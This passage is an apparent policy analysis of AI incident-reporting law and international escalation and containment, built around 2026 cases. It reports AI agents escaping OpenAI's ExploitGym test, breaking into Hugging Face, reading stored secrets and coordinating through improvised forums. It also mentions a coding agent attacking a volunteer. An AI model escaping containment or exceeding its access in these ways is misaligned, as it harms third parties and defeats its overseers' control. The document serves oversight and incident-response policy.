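| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; the AI Office can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
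| AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, December 2027 or later | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The authority of the EU country where the incident occurred | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
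| New York, RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | Developers of the largest models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Developers of the largest models | State authorities | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that spells out how a developer can comply with Article 55. It turns "without undue delay" into four deadlines for a first report:

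- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights

Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. This is the most practical of the schemes because it sets shorter deadlines where a fast response is useful. A port or a power station needs help within days, whereas a discrimination case can wait two weeks.

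Article 73 covers finished systems in sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants, while Article 55 covers the models underneath. The EU has postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems. One of them, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, now starts on 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Article 73 will have little to apply to before then.

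California's 24-hour rule applies only when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police.

The short deadlines in New York and Illinois are an improvement on paper, but even a 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta point out that both states use essentially the same definition as California, and they conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

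Deadlines also depend on when they start to run. California counts from the discovery of the incident, and the Code of Practice counts from when the developer knows that its model was involved. OpenAI could have found the Medicare breach a year late and still reported on time. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly therefore takes on more reporting duties than one that doesn't. Article 55 partly corrects this, because it also requires developers to keep track of serious incidents, but a regulator would have to show that a company's tracking was inadequate.

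### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

The Medicare breach did little to test these laws, because the harm was small and occurred outside Europe and the United States. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 tested them properly, when OpenAI's models escaped an evaluation and broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

When AI models broke out of a leading developer's test environment and hacked another company, the main American law on AI incidents, California's SB 53, did not require a report. California officials said the incident fell below their threshold. That is a fair reading of the law, because nobody was hurt, and the only type of critical safety incident that requires no harm involves a model deceiving its developer. The models did get around their controls, but partly by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which isn't obviously deception.

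OpenAI did report the incident to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. They argue about two separate points.

One is the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face attack arguably led to none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), by contrast, argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable, though future incidents may not be.

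It is also unclear whether the Act covers the event, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law applies to models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the exemption places testing outside the Act. Their argument is stronger because one of the models involved was an internal prototype.

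The case for a duty is fairly weak on the wording of the Act alone. The Code of Practice makes it much stronger, because it names serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI has signed it. The exemption is a more worrying problem than the wording. A legislature can quite easily add "cybersecurity breach" to a list, but the incidents of 2026 came mostly from testing and training, and a law that leaves out testing would miss nearly all of them. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside the laboratory, but it is hard to see why it should still apply once the model has broken into somebody else's computers.

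In the meantime, the company decides whether to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes two episodes that OpenAI did not formally report to the AI Office. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The other came to light only because independent security researchers wrote in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty to report narrowly. That may be right, but the law is vague enough that a cautious company could read it the same way in good faith.

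### The AI Office investigates

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, mentioned them in speeches on 9 and 14 October. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Among other things, the office wants to know whether models run in environments that they can't break out of.

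According to Uuk, the Commission later told journalists that it had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their safety practices. Months after the incidents, the regulator with the strongest reporting law in the world still had to ask which ones had affected the EU.

In the latest news, from early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would avoid the dispute over what counts as a serious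 incident, but not the one over the research exemption.

The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, while SB 53 caps penalties at a million dollars per violation, which is too little to matter much to a large developer. But the EU has trouble checking what companies tell it. In an open letter, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

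### Washington's process

The US federal government addressed this later. At the end of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The visa applications then became public. In October, Curi and colleagues reported that Anthropic's incidents had led the White House to mandate reporting.

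That month, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary guidance on training and testing. It suits the Medicare breach well, since the breach is an almost perfect example of a control incident. The guidance gives the Americans a better starting point than the EU, whose law may exempt the training and testing stage, but companies can ignore it without penalty.

On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. A White House mandate can work without a statute as long as companies want the government's goodwill, which they have strong reasons to want, but the next president could revoke the mandate in a day. Criminal law is a weak substitute because the federal computer fraud statute requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, and in these cases nobody did.

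A firm federal rule would at least simplify reporting for developers. California's law already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

### Nobody has to tell the country that was hit

Each of these duties requires companies to report to the authority that imposed it, so California receives reports under Californian law and the EU receives them under European law. If OpenAI had decided that the Medicare breach was reportable in California, it would have had 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office. SB 53 lets that office pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments.

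The port in country B would be no better off. Its losses are too small to require a report under SB 53, even if the freight company's agent ran on a Californian model. If the model's developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice and the disruption counted as serious and irreversible, the developer should tell the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved. The AI Office would tell country B only if it was an EU member state or if the Office chose to contact it.

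Article 73 is the exception because it requires a provider to report to the country where the incident occurred, wherever in the EU the provider is based. A French company whose hiring software harms applicants in Poland has to tell the Polish authority. This works because both countries are bound by the same law and the Polish authority can rely on French help if the company fails to report. Australia and the United States have no similar arrangement with each other.

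An affected state can pass its own law. Australia's government is considering dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, and OpenAI would have good commercial reasons to obey it. Canada got commitments without such a law. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister promising, among other things, to improve its detection of banned users who return under a second account. Countries with large markets and close ties to Washington can get this kind of attention from developers, but a small country that an agent has accidentally harmed probably can't. And if 190 countries each wrote their own reporting rules, developers would lose time at the start of every incident working out which ones applied.

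### Direct notice or notice through the home state

A developer could tell the affected state itself, or it could tell its own government and leave the rest to diplomats.

The fastest way to warn the victim is for the developer to tell it directly. The developer knows which server its model entered and how, and the victim can close the gap as soon as it hears. Each office that relays the message adds hours or days and may lose some of the technical detail. The victim will also have questions that only the developer can answer. The developer's home government has mixed motives as a go-between, since it may not want to embarrass one of its most valuable companies.

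The main argument for reporting through the home state is that it has more power over the developer. American authorities can force a company in San Francisco to hand over its logs, which Australia cannot easily do. A home government can check whether the company's account is true and whether the same model has caused incidents in other countries. It will usually know whom to call abroad, and its call will get more attention than an unexpected email from a company's security team.

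If an American model broke into a ministry in Tehran, the developer's lawyers would be very unlikely to let the company write to the Iranian government without asking the US government, which might prefer to say nothing. Silence would be risky, because Iranian engineers who traced the intrusion to an American server would naturally suspect an American attack. An early explanation is therefore worth more in this case than in Australia's, but no company should have to decide alone whether to give one to an unfriendly government.

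In most cases, the developer should send one short message simultaneously to the organisation whose system its model entered, that country's national focal point and the developer's own regulator, within 24 hours of identifying the victim. The message would state what the model did, what the developer doesn't yet know and whom to phone. The details could follow in a common format such as the OECD's. If the victim is in a country under sanctions, the developer would tell only its home government, which would then have a fixed time to pass the message on or record why it had not.

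The trigger for notification should be simpler than in the existing laws. A developer can't always know whether its model has caused serious harm abroad, but it can usually see that the model got into a system without permission. That alone should require the developer to notify the victim. This rule would produce some unnecessary messages. For example, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare might have received one about failed attempts. An agency can deal with such messages in a few minutes if someone monitors its inbox.

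The duty would have to be in the law of the developer's home state, where a court can most easily enforce it. California would need to make unauthorised access a trigger for notification and name foreign victims and their governments as recipients. This would be politically difficult because American legislators would be burdening American companies for the benefit of foreigners. They might accept it if other countries promised the same in return, because Chinese and European models will sooner or later break into American systems as well.

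Such a law would be of limited use without someone ready to receive the message. Australia is a rich country with a cyber coordinator, an AI safety institute and a 24-hour security centre, yet nobody read OpenAI's email for a day and a half.

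## When does an incident need more than one country?

Once somebody at Services Australia had read OpenAI's email, the agency could fix the Medicare portal without foreign help. The port in country B can't solve its problem alone, because the agent is still running on a server in country C. Somebody has to tell these cases apart quickly, often before they know most of the facts.

Gomez and colleagues have the most developed proposal for deciding when an incident needs more than one country, a flowchart of eight criteria that officials work through in order. The flowchart has three possible results. "Escalate" means countries must coordinate their response. "Alert" means that other countries or developers should get a warning, or that the affected country needs help. "Discard" means no international response is necessary, though a national one may be.

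| Gate | Question | Result | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Discard if clearly not; keep the case open if unsure | Health: countries report before they have confirmed the cause |
| 2 | Does an exclusion apply, such as military use? | Discard if so | Cybersecurity: NIS2 leaves out national security |
| 3 | Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? | Escalate if so | Health: a single case of smallpox is notifiable |
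| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the whole group together | Finance: banks add up failures with a shared cause |
| 5a | Is there harm of a recognised kind? | If not, skip to gate 6 | Finance: banks sort losses into seven standard types |
| 5b | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate if so | Finance: graded thresholds for serious computer failures |
| 6 | Does the spread of harm require action by several countries? | Escalate or alert | Health: risk of international spread |
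| 7 | Does irreversible harm in one country affect others? | Escalate if so | Finance and health: recovery targets, permanent injury |
| 8 | Did a near miss expose a weakness that others may share? | Alert if so, otherwise discard | Aviation: investigators study near misses without assigning blame |

Gate 6 works well for the port. The incident is escalated because the agent is still active, it can reach ports in other countries, and somebody in country A or C has to stop it. The harm so far has occurred only in country B, which wouldn't be enough by itself. If country B could contain the agent alone, the result would be an alert, unless the spreading harm was irreversible.

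Gate 5b is harder to defend. In the flowchart, severe harm is enough for escalation, even if it all happened in one country and is over. If a hospital's AI system killed 40 patients in one city, the case would go to an international coordinator whether or not the country needed help. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues require both severe harm and cross-border spread, which fits their aim of involving other countries only when a national response is insufficient.

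Nuclear safety rules separate an accident's severity from the duty to notify other countries. Under a 1986 convention, a country must report any accident whose radiation could cross a border, however mild the accident is at home. The seven-level scale of nuclear accidents is for informing the public and does not determine who must be told.

### Triggers that need no proven harm

At gate 3, any of these events means immediate escalation, even if nobody is hurt yet:

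- A model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone steals the weights of a model that would make serious misuse much easier, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- A developer can't confirm that it is still able to correct or shut down an AI system.

Gomez and colleagues chose events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. For example, a developer may notice that its model's weights have been copied but can't see what the thieves do with them. SB 53 requires developers to report such a theft only if it causes harm, so the developer might never have to report it.

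The list would probably have missed most of the break-ins of 2026. The developers could have shut their models down, but they didn't know they had a reason to. A break-in abroad should at least trigger an alert. Full escalation would be excessive for most of these cases, which did little damage and were over by the time anyone noticed.

The term "expert-level help" is also ambiguous. One company might escalate a conversation that another considers no more useful than a textbook, so governments and developers would need to agree on examples in advance and revise them as models improve. The Future Society (2026), which held expert discussions on preventing serious AI incidents, argues that agreed red lines and incident monitoring depend on each other, because monitoring provides the evidence needed to refine and enforce the red lines.

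### Small incidents with a shared cause

Gate 4 is for incidents that look minor on their own. The idea comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on computer failures in the financial sector. It requires financial firms to check every month whether smaller failures with the same apparent cause add up to a major incident over six months.

Gomez and colleagues propose shorter periods, which depend on what the incidents have in common:

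- about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or training data
- about 60 days for a shared setting, such as companion chatbots from different companies that harm the same group of users
- about 90 days for the same behaviour in unrelated models, such as flattery that reinforces users' delusions

The technical period is the shortest because failures in shared infrastructure tend to appear close together, but 30 days looks too short. It would have excluded the first visa application that Anthropic's model filed, in May 2026, from the August group, although it was the same failure at the same company. DORA's six-month period would have covered all 20.

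It would also help to start the period for grouping an incident with others on the day somebody discovers it. Developers found several 2026 incidents months after they occurred, so a period that started when the incident occurred could end before anyone knew about it.

A developer can look for shared technical causes in its own records, but finding the same behaviour in several companies' models requires someone to receive reports from all of them. This is one of the better reasons to have an international coordinator.

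### Harm that nobody can undo

An incident that has stopped spreading can still affect other countries if the damage is irreversible. For example, if an AI system permanently corrupts a financial dataset in one country, other countries whose banks rely on that dataset have to deal with the loss. The EU AI Act mentions irreversibility only for critical infrastructure, and SB 53 doesn't treat it as a separate question.

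At gate 7, officials assess recovery in four steps:

1. Can someone stop the harmful process? They can usually tell within hours.
2. Can the people responsible regain control of the system? This may take days or weeks to establish.
3. Can they restore the data, the model and the rest of the technical system? This takes weeks or months.
4. Can society recover, for example by regaining trust in an institution? The answer may take years.

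Each step gets a value *D* between 0 and 1, the share of the change that nobody can reverse. If nobody can regain control of the system at step 2, that step and all later ones get a 1, because restoring a system requires control of it.

Officials rarely know *D* when the first report arrives, so they use the worst value that fits the evidence and lower it as they learn more. On the first night, the port's engineers might not know whether the agent had also destroyed the backup of the bookings, so they would have to assume *D* = 1 for the technical system. If they found the backup intact in the morning, they would lower the value to nearly 0.

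The reasoning comes from environmental economics. When a mistake would be permanent, it is worth giving something up to keep one's options open until better information arrives. Here that means accepting false alarms, since almost any damage might look permanent in a first report. Officials also have to judge whether the damage affects other countries, which limits escalations, but they may know too little about their neighbours' systems to judge well.

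### Ten incidents through the gates

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten incidents chosen to cover the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control) and some newer problems, such as interacting agents and poisoned training data. For each incident, they worked out the result, the gate that decided it and the evidence available at the time. They then changed some of the facts to see whether the result would change.

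| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity (gate 5b) |
| Grok produces sexual deepfakes on a large scale | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions (gate 6) |
| Researchers get into an exposed database of AI agent accounts | Alert | Near miss (gate 8) |
| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm worldwide | Escalate | Cross-border spread and deaths (gate 6) |
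| A coding agent publishes an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code | Alert | Hazard that could grow (gate 8) |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed use of AI (gate 1) |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion (gate 2) |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the attack (gate 1) |
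| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign | Escalate | Severity of the grouped incidents (gate 5b) |
| A pro-Kremlin network plants false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity (gate 5b) |

The Claude Code incident of September 2025 qualifies for escalation. Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and extract data, with little human help. AI was clearly a cause, and no exclusion applied. Gate 3 did not apply because Anthropic kept control of its model and disrupted the campaign, and the incident matched no earlier pattern. The harm affected infrastructure and privacy. At gate 5b, an incident escalates if it scores 4 or 5 on a five-level scale, and this one scored 4 because the hackers had compromised critical systems in several countries.

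Escalation was a sensible result, but the evidence came only from Anthropic, which had built the model, detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify the central claims.

The ricin case ended at gate 1. In November 2025, Indian authorities made arrests over an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped. If there had been proof that a chatbot helped produce the poison, the case would have escalated immediately at gate 3.

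One fact changed the outcome from no international response to the strongest one. The officials at gate 1 might have no way to check that fact, because Indian investigators and OpenAI would have the accused's chat history. Discarding the case also seems to break the framework's rule that officials should keep a case open when the evidence about AI's role is incomplete. Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status, which would be a clear improvement.

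### Where the classification broke down

The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm. Its upper levels rely on tangible outcomes, and emotional dependence or humiliation is hard to translate into those. In the main analysis, the deepfakes and the chatbot cases both reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none, and the scale has no way to combine harm across categories. It also makes no adjustment for child victims.

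The deepfake and psychological harm cases both escalated because the harm crossed borders, but the evidence for this was stronger for the deepfakes. Regulators in a dozen jurisdictions had opened investigations into them. For psychological harm, OpenAI's estimate of affected users was a worldwide total, and most of the lawsuits and confirmed cases were American. An ongoing harm like this would also satisfy gate 6 permanently, so it needs a trigger based on changes in its rate.

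The framework's periods for grouping incidents did not work for the Russian campaign because investigators connected its parts months or years later, and the framework cannot reopen a group after its period ends. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, add that some state campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found those campaigns, so a coordinator that relied only on reports from AI companies would miss them.

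Gomez and colleagues propose that no subject be excluded, yet they discarded the military case because existing laws exclude military uses. They estimated that it would have been the most severe of the ten. They suggest recording such cases and referring them elsewhere, which is probably the most a civilian coordinator could do.

The test is weak evidence that the framework works. Its designers wrote the questions, chose the incidents and supplied the answers, so the results are closer to worked examples than to a measurement of accuracy. The scoring is also inconsistent. Psychological harm is Level 3 in the main analysis but Level 4 in the detailed results. The Claude Code attack triggers immediate escalation in one passage, but in the detailed results it passes gate 3 and is escalated on severity. The ten incidents also aren't fully independent, since the last one in the table is part of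 the Russian campaign.

The choice of incidents is a larger limitation of the test. The framework discarded three incidents, all at the first two gates, because of AI's role or the military exclusion. No trivial incident went through all eight gates and was then discarded, so we can't estimate from this test how often the framework would raise a false alarm.

A better test would give officials from several countries the same mix of serious and trivial reports, without telling them the expected answers, and measure how often they agreed. Gomez and colleagues call for exercises with policymakers, developers and the public.

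### The numbers that financial firms use

Financial firms in the EU already classify their computer failures with fixed numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) contains the thresholds under DORA, and Gomez and colleagues list these:

- more than 10% of clients affected, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
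- an economic impact of more than €100,000

According to DORA Docs' *Incident classification*, an unofficial guide, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two thresholds. Successful malicious access to a critical service that may lead to data losses counts as major regardless of these thresholds.

Numerical thresholds like these are easy to apply, even in the middle of the night. If the port were a bank, its incident would probably count as major within hours, because a critical service had failed, far more than a tenth of its customers were affected and the losses exceeded €100,000. SB 53's property damage threshold of a billion dollars is thousands of times higher.

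Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents under the DORA thresholds in 2025, or 0.18 per financial firm. According to A-Team Insight's *ESAs’ DORA Incident Report Highlights New Supervisory Focus on ICT Evidence*, about a third had a cross-border impact, but the direct effect on clients and transactions was generally limited. That is about three cross-border incidents a day in one sector of one region. If a global AI coordinator had to call a meeting about each of them, it would have little time for other work.

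Exact numbers did not make reporting uniform, either. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, describes inconsistent reporting practices across the EU.

Similar thresholds could work for AI systems that provide a countable service, such as processing loans or scheduling ships, but chatbots would need different values. By OpenAI's figures, 100,000 people are about 0.014% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so a trivial fault could affect that many within minutes. A 10% threshold would require more than 70 million affected users, and a serious fault could fall short of that.

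Counting affected clients does not help with stolen model weights, because the theft itself affects no clients. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified as major either, since it caused no known outage, affected one country and involved no malicious person. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarises a discussion among AI, nuclear and aviation experts, also warns against relying too heavily on the analogy with industries that use precise probabilities. AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate them.

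Numbers are therefore most useful at gates 5b and 6, where officials can often count victims, losses or countries. Named events work better at gate 3.

### Too few alarms or too many

A narrow trigger misses serious incidents. Before the Canadian school shooting, OpenAI closed the attacker's account over violent content but did not alert the police, because the case fell below its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The police therefore had no chance to decide whether to act on it, though nobody knows whether a warning would have prevented the attack.

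A broad trigger creates a different problem. Suppose that countries receive 3,000 AI incident reports a year, 30 of which really need an international response:

| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents caught | 18 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| False alarms | 30 (1% of the other reports) | 594 (20% of the other reports) |
| Cases for the coordinator | About one a week | About 12 a week |
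| Share of cases that are serious | More than a third | Less than 5% |

The figures are invented, but any trigger for rare events has the same problem. The broad trigger looks better if a false alarm takes a few officials an afternoon to check and a missed incident could kill people. But after months in which more than nine out of ten alarms were false, the officials might start to skim them and miss the serious ones anyway.

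Too many alerts can also discourage reporting. A company that sees a small fault treated as an international incident may play down the next one, or search its logs less carefully. Aviation deals with this by separating investigation from blame, which Gomez and colleagues consider essential to getting enough reports of near misses. An AI coordinator could do the same with alerts, while regulators kept their powers to punish negligence.

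The best way to reduce the trade-off is to make it easy to contact another country. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, proposes using a prearranged technical channel as soon as a foreign connection seems plausible, before anyone makes a public accusation. That is a much lower bar than the gates for escalation, and it suits a phone call between engineers. The bar for convening several governments should be much higher, because a duty officer could handle 12 such calls a week, but governments could not hold 12 crisis meetings.

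### Who decides, and what happens if they disagree

No single party can answer all the questions in the flowchart, because the developer, the affected state, the home state and the coordinator each have different facts.

Each also has reasons to give a wrong answer. A developer may play down an incident to protect its reputation, and its home state may help. An affected state may exaggerate to get help, or hide an embarrassing weakness in its systems. A coordinator that depends on its members for money may hesitate to offend a powerful one.

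Any of the four should therefore be able to escalate an incident, and none should be able to block another's escalation. A developer should be required to escalate the events at gate 3. An affected state should be able to escalate when it needs action abroad, even if it can't yet prove that AI was involved. The home state could object and supply evidence, but the case would stay open in the meantime. The coordinator would review the case within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, and either keep it open or downgrade it with written reasons. Similarly, the affected country can't veto a WHO emergency declaration.

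Suppose country B escalates the port incident and country A replies that its freight company's agent is working normally. The coordinator would immediately send country B's warning and country A's objection to countries A and C and to other ports. If the cloud provider's logs later showed that a human hacker was responsible, the coordinator would downgrade the case and pass it to the cybersecurity teams. The other ports would already have been warned if the logs instead showed that the agent was responsible.

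Countries need to agree on such a procedure beforehand. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising everything in an AI crisis would probably take too long, and that states should have tools ready for particular situations even without a comprehensive treaty. Escalation would bring country A into talks but would not by itself oblige anyone there to shut down the agent.

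## Who can stop an AI system that is doing harm abroad?

To stop an AI agent that is scrambling a port's bookings, somebody has to end its run, cut off its model, switch off its server or block its traffic. Talks between governments won't do this. Different organisations control these measures, and most are private companies outside the country where the harm occurs.

### Six means of containment

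The times below are rough estimates for a well-prepared organisation, counted from the moment somebody decides to act.

| Means | Who holds it | Time needed | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the run | Whoever operates the agent: a business, or the developer during a test | Minutes | Other agents with the same fault |
| Cutting a user's access to the model | The company that hosts the model | Minutes | Other users' agents; the user can switch to another model |
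| Withdrawing the model | The developer, if it hosts the model | Hours to days | Copies that people have downloaded |
| Shutting down cloud machines | The cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Copies on other providers' machines |
| Blocking traffic | Network operators, sometimes on a government's order | Hours to days | Everything outside that network or country |
| Isolating the victim's systems | The victim | Minutes to hours | The agent itself |

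Ending the run does the least collateral damage because it stops one agent without affecting other customers. Withdrawing a model does the most because it also disables unrelated services, such as a hospital's booking assistant that uses the same model as the shipping agent. A developer will understandably hesitate to withdraw a model to protect one foreign port.

The port can isolate its own systems without anyone's permission, but it would then have to schedule ships by hand. The cloud provider can stop the agent by suspending the server, even without knowing what the agent is, and can keep the server's logs intact.

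Companies can use these means quickly once they know about a problem. Anthropic contained the contractors' misuse of its models within 90 minutes of learning of it, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes. It can take much longer to decide that something needs to be stopped.

### What governments can order

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes this as the last of three graduated powers, after the powers to demand information and to evaluate the model. The office can back these powers with fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

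That procedure suits a model that has been unsafe for months, but it can't stop an agent overnight. The Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act was to send information requests to more than 30 companies, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A recall also does little when the dangerous model is an internal prototype that was never on the market.

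The United States could act faster under a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists triggers including a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

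*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill would require developers to report only events outside structured testing, although most of the 2026 incidents began during such testing. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects to kill-switch proposals more generally because they leave unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

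An American order would have unusually wide effects, because if the developer hosts its model, shutting it down in California also stops it in Kenya and Brazil. That is useful when an agent is attacking a port in Brazil, but a Kenyan hospital that depends on the model would have no say in the decision and might get no warning.

Governments can also use informal pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models and later rescinded its restrictions on two AI companies. Such pressure can work quickly, but only for a government whose goodwill the company needs.

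### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

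They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Such tampering could have spread the damage to its users.

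The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a relay. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | No wider response |
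| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service | OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and contains it on its own servers |
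| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | It reports the attack to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | It asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI's staff | They begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | It tells Hugging Face and blocks the test entirely |
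| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out serious alerts, flagged the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change suggests that the earlier alerts hadn't worked well enough.

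None of that stopped the agents themselves, many of which had already finished. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators they identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little of use there. Other agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

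On the last day, agents did serious damage while people were still investigating. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained control of a machine in its cloud. An automatic pause at 12:03 might have prevented both. Automatic pauses would also interrupt research after every false alarm, but that is a minor drawback in a test where models are supposed to attack things.

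The two companies needed each other's evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that the companies first communicated about the hack around that date. OpenAI's message of 17 July is consistent with this if it was only a customer's enquiry.

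By then, Hugging Face had called the FBI, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. It is less clear whom OpenAI told in Washington. Combs (2026) put that question to the FBI, the White House cyber office and OpenAI for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* and got no answer. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed. OpenAI notified the maker of the software its agents had exploited and the owners of other affected services.

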